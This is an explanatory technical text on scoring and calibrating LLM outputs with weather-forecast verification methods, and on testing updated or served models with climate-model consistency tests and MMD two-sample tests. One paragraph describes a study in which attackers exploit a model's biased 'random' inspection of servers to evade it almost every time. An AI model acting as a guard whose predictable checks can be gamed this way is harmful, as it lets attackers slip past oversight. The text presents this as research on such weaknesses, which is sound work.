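Some answers are numbers. The customer who has been self-employed for fourteen months might ask how much longer she has to wait, and the right answer is ten months. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to such cases. For every threshold $z$, it takes the forecast probability $F(z)$ that the value is at most $z$, computes the squared error against what happened, and adds up the results over all thresholds:

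$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz$$

For an ensemble of $M$ values $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and a true value $y$, this works out as

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|$$

The first term is the average distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. A small ensemble gets too little credit because the double sum includes each member's zero distance from itself. The "fair" version corrects this by replacing $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$, which estimates the score the same model would get with unlimited runs. If the truth is 10 months and five runs answer 10, 10, 10, 12 and 24, the ordinary score is 0.8 months and the fair score is 0.2. The correction works only on average over many questions. If the runs instead answer 10, 10, 10, 10 and 24, the fair score is zero even though one run was badly wrong.

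For a yes-or-no answer, the same correction subtracts $p(1-p)/(M-1)$ from each squared error in the Brier score.

The rank histogram checks whether the observation behaves like one more member of the ensemble. UCAR's example is a temperature forecast with ten members. The sorted members divide the temperature scale into eleven intervals, including one below the lowest member and one above the highest. If the observation comes from the same distribution as the members, it is equally likely to fall into any of the eleven. With $M$ members, the observation has $M+1$ possible ranks, each with probability $1/(M+1)$. The forecaster records the rank for each forecast and plots the counts. A reliable ensemble produces a flat histogram. A U shape means that the observation falls outside the ensemble too often, so the spread is too small, and a dome means that the spread is too large. A slope indicates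 a bias.

A flat histogram is necessary for reliability but doesn't guarantee it. UCAR warns that biases in different weather regimes can average out over a season. An ensemble that is too narrow in stormy weeks and too wide in calm ones can have a roughly flat histogram overall. The histogram is also flat for an ensemble of ten past temperatures for the date, drawn at random without regard to today's weather. That ensemble matches the climate but has no information about tomorrow. Forecasters therefore check the histogram separately for different conditions and use it together with a proper score.

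A further check compares spread with error. If the truth behaves like another member of an ensemble of $M$ forecasts, the squared error of the ensemble mean should on average equal the ensemble variance times $1 + 1/M$. Forecasters often report the ratio of spread to error, which should be close to one. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) reports this ratio for an ensemble built from an AI weather model. It was 1.03 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.93 for ten days ahead. At one day, the operational ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF had a ratio of 1.24. The AI ensemble's spread therefore matched its errors more closely at that range, but its errors were larger and its CRPS was 71% worse.

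### A reliability table for the loan assistant

These methods apply directly to a language model wherever a true answer exists. The validator sorts the model's answers by verdict and treats the share of runs that give each verdict as that verdict's forecast probability.

Suppose the validator collects 200 customer questions and a lending officer decides for each whether the customer is eligible. The assistant answers each question five times. The invented results are:

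| Runs answering "eligible" | Forecast probability | Questions | Customers eligible | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 60 | 51 | 85% |

The assistant is overconfident. Its runs all gave the same answer on each of 140 questions, and that answer was wrong on 17 of them. The average gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of questions, is 11 percentage points. Machine-learning papers call this average the expected calibration error (ECE) and usually compute it for the most frequent answer. It isn't a proper score, because an assistant that ignored the question and answered "eligible" in 44% of runs, the overall share of eligible customers, would have an ECE of zero.

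The Brier score is 0.154, with a reliability penalty of 0.013, a resolution of 0.106 and an uncertainty of 0.246. The skill score is about 0.37 relative to the constant 44% forecast, so the assistant's answers are informative. Perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score by only 0.013. Most of the remaining error comes from questions on which the assistant can't tell eligible customers from ineligible ones, and only a better assistant or a better system prompt would fix that.

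Part of the apparent overconfidence comes from the small number of runs. If the assistant has a 90% probability of answering "eligible" to a question, all five runs will return "eligible" more often than not, which puts the question in the 100% row. The fair version of the Brier score, which adjusts for the number of runs, is 0.140. More runs per question would place questions in the table's rows more accurately. More questions would make the observed frequencies more reliable, since the one in the 40% row is based on only ten customers.

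### Whether frequent answers are more often right

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran this kind of test on a large scale. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from models in four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. A second model grouped answers that meant the same thing. Across more than 650 experiments, base models, which have learned only to continue text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even if they had fewer than a billion parameters.

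The proposed explanation is that a base model is trained with a proper score, a logarithmic penalty on the text that actually follows. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, simply reducing that probability would lower its penalty, so training should already have made that correction. The argument assumes that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but doubtful for a long calculation.

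Further training with human preferences or rewards doesn't use a proper score, and models trained this way were often miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one trained on preferences between answers, which was significantly miscalibrated. Writing out reasoning also made models miscalibrated in mathematics, though not always overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, because their most frequent answer was nearly always right even when it was only a weak plurality of their answers.

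*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and the expected calibration error by 13.1%. The chat format in which people normally use these models raised the error by a further 2.7%. The bank's assistant is instruction-tuned and uses a chat format, so the good results for base models offer its validator little reassurance.

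*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found, across 265,000 samples, that a model's agreement with itself is an unreliable sign that its answer is right. Participants in a graduate course had models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family answer each question 50 times, using questions from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The more often a model repeated its majority answer, the more likely that answer was to be right in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong.

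Ding's Brier scores on GPQA ran from 0.26 to 0.42. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than every model and prompt in the comparison. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best score, which fits poorly with the finding that reasoning breaks calibration. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither settles what reasoning does in general.

Ding's data are limited because the participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. A smaller rerun with recorded versions gave GPT-4.1 the same 89% average agreement, with 48% accuracy. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, but an exploratory check on three newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence in the most advanced one.

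Agreement between runs still has some use for ranking answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but noted that it "is not a correctness probability". A validator can use disagreement between runs to choose which questions the lending officer should look at first. To treat 90% agreement as a 90% chance of being right, the validator needs a reliability table for that assistant and that kind of question.

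### Asking a model to sample from a known distribution

Another kind of test gives the model an explicit distribution to reproduce, so the correct spread is known exactly. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw numbers from fifteen standard distributions. In one version, each model returned one number in each of 1,000 separate calls. Ten models failed the statistical test for all fifteen distributions, and the other passed for one.

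One task was to simulate a biased coin that gives 1 with 70% probability. Eight of the models missed the target frequency by 27 to 32 percentage points, roughly the error from answering 1 every time. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single response, it could use its earlier numbers to partly balance the later ones, but the median model still passed only 7% of the tests. The failures also affect practical work. When asked to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer placed at random, GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at option C 54.6% of the time and at option A 4.5%.

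A test with 1,000 draws can detect departures too small to matter, but these departures are large. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) showed how an attacker can exploit such a bias. They told a model to guard four servers by inspecting one at random on each request. An attacker succeeds 75% of the time against a perfectly random guard, whichever server they attack. Against three Gemini models, the attacker could succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time by attacking the server that the model almost never inspected.

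Later training seems to do harm here, too. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on a single digit, while its base version put no more than 14% on any. Further training can partly reverse this. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on mathematical distributions improved sampling from distributions not included in that training. The same training also reduced Qwen3-14B's preference for Wednesday, when asked for a random weekday, from about 80% to about 40%.

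A model can therefore describe a distribution correctly and still fail to produce it. If the assistant writes that an applicant has a 70% chance of approval, the validator can't infer that 70% of its runs would say "approved", or infer from the runs what probability it would state. But a model that is bad at imitating dice may still give informative frequencies on factual questions, as the base models did for Nakkiran and colleagues, so the validator needs to test the two abilities separately.

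### Where the comparison with weather is weak

Instruments record the actual weather within days of a forecast. Many prompts have no such outcome, because no later observation will show which summary of a contract was correct or which wording of a refusal letter was best. The validator can ask experts to judge the outputs for some of these prompts, but then the experts' disagreements become part of the measurement.

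Without a true answer, a validator can at least check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested this in 21 models that return a probability for each permitted answer. For instance, the probabilities of "the customer asks for a refund" and "the customer does not ask for a refund" should add up to one, and the order of the options shouldn't matter. The models passed 56.5% to 83.9% of the tests overall and did worst on negations. But a dummy that ignored the question and gave every option the same probability passed 89.4%, more than any real model, with an accuracy of only 39.8%. Like a rank histogram, these tests can reveal a fault but can't show that the answers are right.

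Spread also means something different for the assistant. Tomorrow's weather is uncertain given everything the forecaster can measure today, so a good ensemble has to spread out. The bank's rule already determines the correct answer, so the ideal spread of verdicts is zero. When the correct verdict is "ineligible", an assistant that says "eligible" in 10% of runs gives one customer in ten wrong advice. Calibration is a sensible goal for questions whose answers the model can't know from the prompt or its training, but it doesn't excuse varying verdicts on the loan rule. Proper scores already favor a correct verdict in every run, which gets a Brier score of 0, while a perfectly calibrated 60% forecast has an expected score of 0.24.

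Samples from one model also share its errors. A hundred samples estimate the assistant's error rate on a question more precisely than five, but if the assistant misreads the rule, they will all tend to misread it the same way. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three additional samples all supported the original mistake for four of nine wrong answers by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Claude Sonnet model. These counts are tiny, but larger experiments also suggest that samples share errors.

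Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem are identical, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Reasoning raised the probability of a match in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems the model repeatedly got wrong both with and without reasoning.

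Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But when a reasoning model is wrong, its runs are more likely to agree on the same wrong answer, so disagreement between runs is a less reliable sign of error.

Weather ensembles have this trouble too, because all the members may come from one physical model and share its biases. *Ensemble-Stat Tool*, part of the documentation for the widely used forecast verification package MET, explains that if five of ten members predict rain, the relative frequency of rain is 0.5. That frequency could count as a probability only if it were calibrated, which the documentation calls "unlikely".

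*From Hallucination to Reliability*, by the philosopher Rathkopf (2026), turns this into a general argument about generative models. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that if 30 of 100 ensemble members predict rain, that doesn't by itself make the probability of rain 30%, because the members result from the modellers' choices and are not a random sample of tomorrow's possible weather. Rathkopf applies this claim to SEEDS, an AI system that extends a few conventional forecasts into an ensemble of typically 512. Its developers corrected its biases and compared its probabilities with held-out weather data, using measures such as the CRPS and the Brier score. Rathkopf argues that only this record justifies reading the ensemble's frequencies as probabilities, and only while future conditions resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter.

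Rathkopf also argues that an ensemble can tolerate some members that depict impossible weather, as long as they are "not too common and not too correlated". Althoubi's results show that faulty outputs from language models are often too correlated. Using several models instead of one helps less than it would if their errors were independent, since Ding found signs that GPT and Claude models pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

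### What the methods require

These objections are reasons to test a language model's frequencies before reading them as probabilities, but they count much less against the tests themselves. The Brier score compares a number with an outcome, and it works the same way whether the number came from a physical simulation, a person or a hundred runs of a chatbot. It needs only repeated cases and a target that the validator has stated in advance.

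For the loan assistant, the target can be the lending officer's verdict rather than a future event, and the ideal spread is then zero. The target can also be the output distribution of an approved version. A run from that version can then replace the weather observation in the rank histogram. Tests of served models use this idea, and climate modellers do something similar when they check new code against an ensemble of accepted runs.

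Unlike a weather service, which gets thousands of new observations a day for free, the bank's validator has to pay for each of the lending officer's verdicts. The 200 questions must also resemble those that customers ask. When the provider changes the model, the reliability table describes a configuration that no longer exists. Weather services have the same problem when they upgrade a forecasting system, so they run the new version on past dates for which they already have observations. The validator can likewise put the 200 stored questions to the new assistant and build a new table from the old verdicts, provided the bank hasn't changed its lending rules.

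## How climate modellers accept a changed model without identical output

Weather services judge a new forecasting system by comparing its forecasts with the weather that followed. Climate modellers often have the narrower task of showing that a change which shouldn't affect the simulated climate doesn't. The bank's validator has the same task when the provider moves the approved assistant to new serving software.

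### How a rounding error becomes different weather

The Community Earth System Model (CESM) simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado leads its development, and the model had about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015. CESM produces bit-for-bit identical output when the machine, version, settings and number of processors stay the same, so modellers can check it under those conditions by comparing two output files.

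A new supercomputer or compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) breaks this check because it can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding, just as batch size does in a language model. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences grow. If two runs start with temperatures about $10^{-14}$ degrees apart, the difference reaches the size of ordinary weather-measurement errors within hours, and from then on the runs have different weather. They may still have the same climate, meaning the same long-run statistics.

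Modellers used to check whether a new machine changed a model's climate by simulating about 400 years on it and asking a senior climate scientist to compare the results with those from a trusted machine. This was slow, expensive and subjective. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Consistency Tests for ESM Development*, add that "climate-changing" has no clear definition. The developers therefore test statistically whether the new runs can be distinguished from runs of the accepted version instead.

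### The CESM consistency test

Baker and colleagues first built a reference ensemble by running the accepted version 151 times on a trusted machine. Each run covered one simulated year and differed only in its starting temperature, which they changed by a random amount of about $10^{-14}$ degrees. For every run they computed the annual global mean of each of 120 output variables. The 151 runs show how much each annual mean varies by chance, although one year is too short to establish a climate.

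Checking each variable against its own range would not work well, because many variables move together. In the ensemble, 52 of the 120 were highly correlated, so a single departure could show up dozens of times. Principal component analysis replaces the variables with uncorrelated combinations of them. For a run in which variable $j$ has the annual mean $x_j$, the score on component $k$ is

$$s_k = \sum_j P_{jk}\,\frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

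where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the variable's mean and standard deviation across the ensemble, and the weights $P_{jk}$ make the scores uncorrelated. The scores also reveal odd combinations. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the example of a run with heavy rain and no clouds, where each value might be normal but the pair is not.

To test a new setup, a user makes three one-year runs. A component fails in a run if its score lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble mean. The setup fails if at least three of the first 50 components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

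Price-Broncucia and colleagues derive the false alarm rate of this rule by assuming that the scores are normally distributed and that their standard deviations are known exactly. An unchanged model's score falls outside two standard deviations with probability $r = 0.0455$. The probability that one component does so in at least two of three runs is

$$p = 3r^2(1-r) + r^3 \approx 0.006$$

and the probability that at least three of $N$ components do so is

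$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

With 50 components this is about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues, who chose the settings by simulation, report a rate of 0.5%. Real rates tend to be higher than the formula gives because an ensemble only estimates the standard deviations, and underestimates those of the smaller components.

The settings may need to change for a larger model. CESM 2.3 has 275 usable atmospheric variables, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues needed 130 components to capture 95% of their variance. With the old cutoff of two standard deviations, the formula gives a false alarm rate of about 4.4%. They widened the cutoff to 2.24 standard deviations and enlarged the reference ensemble to 1,800 runs.

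### What the test caught and missed

Baker and colleagues then tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew. The five they expected to be harmless, such as using another compiler or switching off code optimization, all passed, with no more than two failing components each.

Climate scientists also suggested eleven parameter changes that they expected to alter the climate, such as lower dust emissions or a different humidity threshold for clouds. Ten failed the test, with 9 to 45 components out of range. The eleventh, which slightly weakened the model's horizontal smoothing, passed with only one component out of range. It mainly affected small-scale behavior and extremes, such as heavy rainfall, which barely change annual global means. The test missed this change because none of its variables would show it.

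Results on other supercomputers were less clear. Of nine combinations of machine and compiler that CESM officially supported, three failed the test with four or five failing components, just over the limit of three. The team repeated the test seven times on each of two machines that had failed and compared all the runs with four reference ensembles built in different ways. Some repeats passed and others failed, so a single result near the limit was weak evidence.

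The test has also found real faults. A new version of the sea-ice code was supposed to leave the climate unchanged, but it failed on every supported machine, and the developers then found several errors. An early version of the test exposed a bug in the cloud code that appeared on only one machine, which stored the bytes of each number in the opposite order from the others.

### Nine time steps instead of a year

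*Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) shortens each run from a simulated year to nine time steps, about four and a half simulated hours. Each run then takes about one-seventieth as much computation. The test uses values from the ninth step instead of annual averages, and its reference ensemble has 350 runs.

For each change, the team made 30 runs and applied the test to all 4,060 possible sets of three. The long and short tests agreed on most changes, but these are some of the exceptions:

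| Change | Sets failing the one-year test | Sets failing the nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker horizontal smoothing | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Different random number generator | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different time-stepping method | 2.5% | 100% |
| Surface north of 57° reflects no sunlight | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Much faster drainage from the soil | 30.7% | 0.1% |

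The short test reliably catches the weaker smoothing that went undetected in 2015, because a year of averaging has not diluted the effect. It also flags a new random number generator, which makes no difference to the climate in the long run. It misses a change in how much sunlight the surface of the far north reflects, because the runs start on 1 January, when the region is dark and the change hardly matters. Milroy and colleagues had to construct the last two cases, since none of the changes that scientists and engineers suggested passed the short test and failed the long one. They recommend starting with the short test and using the long one only if the model fails it.

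They also explain one of the borderline machines. Its processors could multiply and add in a single step, rounding once instead of twice, and the machine passed when this feature was turned off. On a newer machine, 77.2% of the sets failed with the feature on and none failed with it off. Rounding once should be more accurate, so the failing setup may well have been the better one. Price-Broncucia and colleagues stress that the test can show that two versions differ but not which is correct.

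The consistency test can separate a faulty rewrite from a sound one where simpler measures can't. Price-Broncucia and colleagues rewrote a small piece of the atmospheric model MPAS-A twice, once correctly and once with an off-by-one error. Both versions changed the wind fields by similar amounts compared with the original code, but the correct version failed the consistency test in 0.22% of sets of runs and the faulty one failed in all of them.

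### Correcting for 120 tests at once

The US Department of Energy's climate model, E3SM, undergoes a similar test every night, described in *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2026). The test uses a low-resolution version of the model and compares 30 new runs with 30 reference runs. It compares each of 120 variables separately instead of using principal components. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value for each variable.

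If the model hasn't changed, each variable has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. With 120 independent variables, that would mean six false rejections a night on average, and at least one on 99.8% of nights. Under the original rule, the model therefore failed only if the number of rejected variables exceeded a threshold. The developers set the threshold at 13 by repeatedly comparing random subsets of one large ensemble. Kelleher and Mahajan put it at 11 for a newer version of E3SM. Finding the threshold takes a lot of computing, and a major revision of the model can make the threshold out of date. The rule also doesn't account for how small the p-values are, so a variable that has clearly changed counts no more than one with a p-value just below 0.05.

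Kelleher and Mahajan replaced the count with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which works as follows:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare the $i$-th p-value with its own limit, $q\,i/m$, where $q$ is the chosen rate, here 5%.
3. Find the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le q\,i/m$, and reject that variable and all those with smaller p-values.
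4. Fail the model if this leaves any variable rejected.

With 120 variables, the limits are about 0.0004 for the smallest p-value, 0.0008 for the next, and so on up to 0.05. One variable with a p-value of 0.0001 is enough to fail the model. Ten variables at 0.004 also fail it, because the tenth limit is 0.0042, although the old rule allowed ten rejections. A model with fifteen variables at 0.03 now passes, because the fifteenth limit is about 0.006, but it would have failed under the old rule.

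The method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. If nothing has changed, every rejection is false, so the share is 100% whenever the test rejects anything. Keeping the expected share at or below 5% therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, and nobody has to estimate a threshold. The original proof assumed independent tests, but Kelleher and Mahajan cite later work showing that the method doesn't strictly need independence.

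They compared the two rules over 53 nights when the model's output was known to be unchanged, so every failure was a false alarm. The old rule gave four false alarms (7.5%) and the corrected one gave one (1.9%). These counts are too small to show much, because a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give four or more in about 27% of 53-night periods, even if the nights were independent. Resampling from large ensembles gives better evidence of a modest improvement, with the average rate falling from 4.6% to 3.2%.

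The correction also improved the test's power to detect real changes in most cases. Kelleher and Mahajan changed a cloud parameter by known amounts and recorded how often each rule detected the change. For a 5% change, the detection rate rose from over 80% to over 90% with the correction. For a 1% change, both rules flagged the model only 3% to 4% of the time, no more often than they flagged an unchanged model. If a model with new code passes, the code's effect is therefore probably smaller than that of a 5% change in the cloud parameter.

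### A protocol for the loan assistant

Kelleher and Mahajan suggest using their method on AI-based climate models, which also produce maps of numbers. For language models, others have proposed parts of the procedure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of test cases whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change, and comparing the results with earlier ones without requiring identical text. *CASPER* (2026) looks for changes in slices, which are groups of related cases on which the model should do about equally well, rather than in single cases or the total score.

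*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) comes closest to the climate tests. It samples answers before and after a change and tests whether the difference in meaning exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. None of these works carries out the whole climate procedure, which includes an approved reference, a calibrated test and rules for renewal. The protocol that follows is adapted from the climate tests, and its numbers are illustrative.

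The validator first approves a reference, which must be good as well as stable because the test will preserve its mistakes. For the loan assistant, the validator could base approval on the lending officer's verdicts on the 200 stored questions. The validator then records the configuration and runs every question once per round, with rounds at both quiet and busy hours. A total of 120 rounds, the size of Kelleher and Mahajan's large ensembles, requires 24,000 runs.

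The next step is to choose the features, which are the numbers that take the place of temperature and rainfall. For each slice of questions, they might include the share of replies that say "eligible", the share that cite the right rule, the share that refer the customer to a person, and the average length. The validator should also count bad combinations, such as a reply that cites the two-year rule but tells someone with fourteen months of accounts to apply. Twenty slices with six features each would give 120 features.

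Either climate design could use these features to decide whether to accept a new version. The CESM design needs more reference rounds than features, so at least 121, but only three rounds, or 600 runs, for each new version. The E3SM design needs 30 new rounds, or 6,000 runs, each time. For the assistant, the extra runs are probably worthwhile. Three runs per question give little information about a feature that is either present or absent, and the cutoffs in the CESM test assume roughly normal scores. A global mean over thousands of grid points is much closer to normal than a count of wrong verdicts on ten questions.

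The validator sets the false alarm rate before seeing any new runs. At 5%, a nightly test would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and at 0.5% about two. To check the actual rate, the validator can repeatedly draw two separate sets of 30 rounds from the 120 reference rounds and count how often the test wrongly reports a difference.

Known changes then show what the test can detect. In a medical case study, Rauba and colleagues changed details that should not affect the advice, such as a patient's name, and details that should, such as cholesterol. They counted how often their test reported a difference in each group. They were comparing models, however, and a reported difference after a name change can mean that the test is wrong or that the model really treats the names differently. Calibrating the test itself requires harmless changes that cannot alter the output distribution. New reference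 rounds from another week would work, as long as the provider has changed nothing.

The test also needs to catch harmful changes. When Rauba and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4, only two differed significantly. Different models are unlikely to share an output distribution, so most of the others probably passed because the test had low statistical power. The bank's validator could create a known fault by deleting the two-year rule from the system prompt, replacing "two years" with "one year", or substituting a smaller model. To find the smallest detectable change, the validator can take 5%, 10% or 20% of the runs from the damaged version and the rest from the approved one. If the test nearly always catches the 10% mixture for a given fault, a pass makes a fault of that kind and size unlikely.

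The questions must also include cases that a fault would affect. Suppose an update turns "at least two years" into "more than two years". Only customers with exactly 24 months of accounts get different advice, and if none of the 200 questions describes such a customer, more runs won't reveal the change. For the same reason, the nine-step climate test missed a change in reflected sunlight during the polar night, when there is no sunlight to reflect.

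A failure should lead to an investigation, not automatic rejection, since the new version may be better. If the lending officer finds the new behavior acceptable, the validator approves it and collects a new reference. CESM's developers build a new ensemble when they knowingly change the simulated climate, which happens several times a year. E3SM's developers build one after experts approve the change.

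The validator shouldn't replace the reference just because an updated model passes. Suppose each of ten updates raises the rate of wrong advice by one percentage point. If the validator replaced the reference after every pass, each comparison would involve a one-point difference and might miss it. The tenth update would still be ten points worse than the original reference.

### Where text is harder

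A climate model outputs numbers, but a language model outputs text, and someone has to extract features from its replies. Nobody can read 6,000 replies for every update, so a program or a second language model has to do most of the extraction. If that second model changes, the test may show a difference even though the assistant has stayed the same. The validator should therefore freeze the second model as part of the test, and store the replies so that any new grader can grade both the old and new ones.

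The method's largest gap is that it can miss rare failures. Suppose one of the 120 features is wrong advice on the fourteen-month question, and the reference never gives that advice in 30 runs. For this feature alone to fail the new version, its p-value must be below about 0.0004. In an exact test for an increase, that takes at least ten wrong replies in the 30 new runs. A new version that misleads 10% of these customers would produce about three. Kelleher and Mahajan cite earlier climate work in which extremes of temperature and rainfall often looked the same in ensembles of about 60 runs, even when the averages had clearly changed. Serious but rare errors therefore need their own test, with many more runs and a fixed limit on how often they may occur.

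The climate recipe also discards every variable that doesn't vary across the reference ensemble, because it can't divide by a standard deviation of zero. For the assistant, the features that never vary may be the most important. If the approved version never disclosed another customer's details in 24,000 runs, a single disclosure by the new version deserves attention, whatever the overall test result. The validator can list these features separately and send any occurrence to a person for review.

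With enough runs, however, the test will detect differences that no customer would care about, such as more frequent use of the word "certainly". Choosing features that matter to the bank helps, but the bank must also set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference in those features that it will accept.

Climate modellers can rerun old code to add to a reference ensemble at any time, but a bank that rents a hosted model may lose access to the approved version when the provider retires it. The validator therefore has to collect enough reference runs, including those for calibrating the test, while that version is still in service.

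## Testing whether a served model matches its reference

The protocol adapted from the climate tests compares features the validator chose, such as the share of replies that cite the right rule. Other tests compare the replies themselves or the model's token probabilities. Researchers developed these tests for people who use a language model through an API, an interface for sending requests from one program to another, and can't see what runs behind it. A provider may quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. It may also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that identifies the text as machine-written, or set the model up incorrectly. All of these alter the output distribution, often without users knowing.

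### Two samples and one decision

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor draws one set of answers from a trusted distribution $P$ and another from the service's distribution $Q$, with the same prompts and sampling settings, and decides whether a single distribution could have produced both. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability of choosing prompt $x$, the null hypothesis is

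$$\pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

For an open-weight model, the auditor can get the trusted answers by running the published weights on its own machine. It can also use answers the same service gave at an earlier date. The bank's validator has only the second option if the assistant runs on a closed model.

Testing is difficult because there are so many possible answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than $10^{51}$ possible ten-token sequences. Two samples of long answers may have no answer in common even if the same model produced both, so the test needs some measure of how similar two answers are.

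### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of answers within each sample with the similarity between the samples. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two answers from the trusted model and $z$ and $z'$ two answers from the service, all to the same prompt. For a similarity function $k$, known as a kernel,

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathrm{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathrm{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}[k(y,z)]$$

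averaged over the prompts. If the two distributions are the same, the three expectations are equal and the MMD is zero.

Gao and colleagues use a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ. The kernel counts the positions where they agree. Dividing by the length $L$ gives identical answers a similarity of 1:

$$k(y,z) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = z_i\}$$

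Suppose the trusted model and the service each answer the fourteen-month question three times, and treat each word as one token:

| Trusted model | Service |
|---|---|
| You cannot apply yet | You can apply now |
| You cannot apply yet | You can apply now |
| You cannot apply now | You cannot apply yet |

The average similarity is 0.833 for the three pairs within the trusted sample, 0.667 for the three pairs within the service's sample, and 0.694 for the nine pairs that take one answer from each. The estimated MMD is therefore $0.833 + 0.667 - 2 \times 0.694 \approx 0.11$.

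A permutation test shows whether 0.11 is large. It pools the six answers, divides them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways, and recomputes the MMD each time. Four of the ten divisions give at least 0.11, so the p-value is 40%. The test therefore gives no evidence of a difference, although two of the service's three answers give the customer wrong advice. Six answers are too few, since even the most lopsided division would have a p-value of 10%. The kernel also doesn't measure meaning, so swapping "cannot" for "can" counts exactly as much as swapping "yet" for "now".

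Other kernels make the test sensitive to different changes. If the kernel records only whether both answers are correct, the MMD becomes the squared difference in accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 80% gives an MMD of 0.01. This test ignores harmless rewording but also misses any change that leaves accuracy the same. A kernel that counts only identical texts can in principle detect every difference between two distributions, but it needs a great many samples because small samples of long answers contain few duplicates.

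### What the test detected

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues prompted five open-weight models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, in up to 50 tokens each. They compared each original model with quantized and watermarked versions. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%.

The test's power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Hamming kernel doesn't capture the difference. The difference may also be very small, since there is only weak evidence that rounding changes the output distribution as well as single answers.

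The test was better at detecting further training. After only 42 training steps on new data, it distinguished the retrained Llama-3 8B from the original more than half the time, even when the new data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Training on one subject can therefore detectably change a model's answers about another. Complete swaps of one model for another were even easier to detect. The test caught all of them except between some pairs within the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%.

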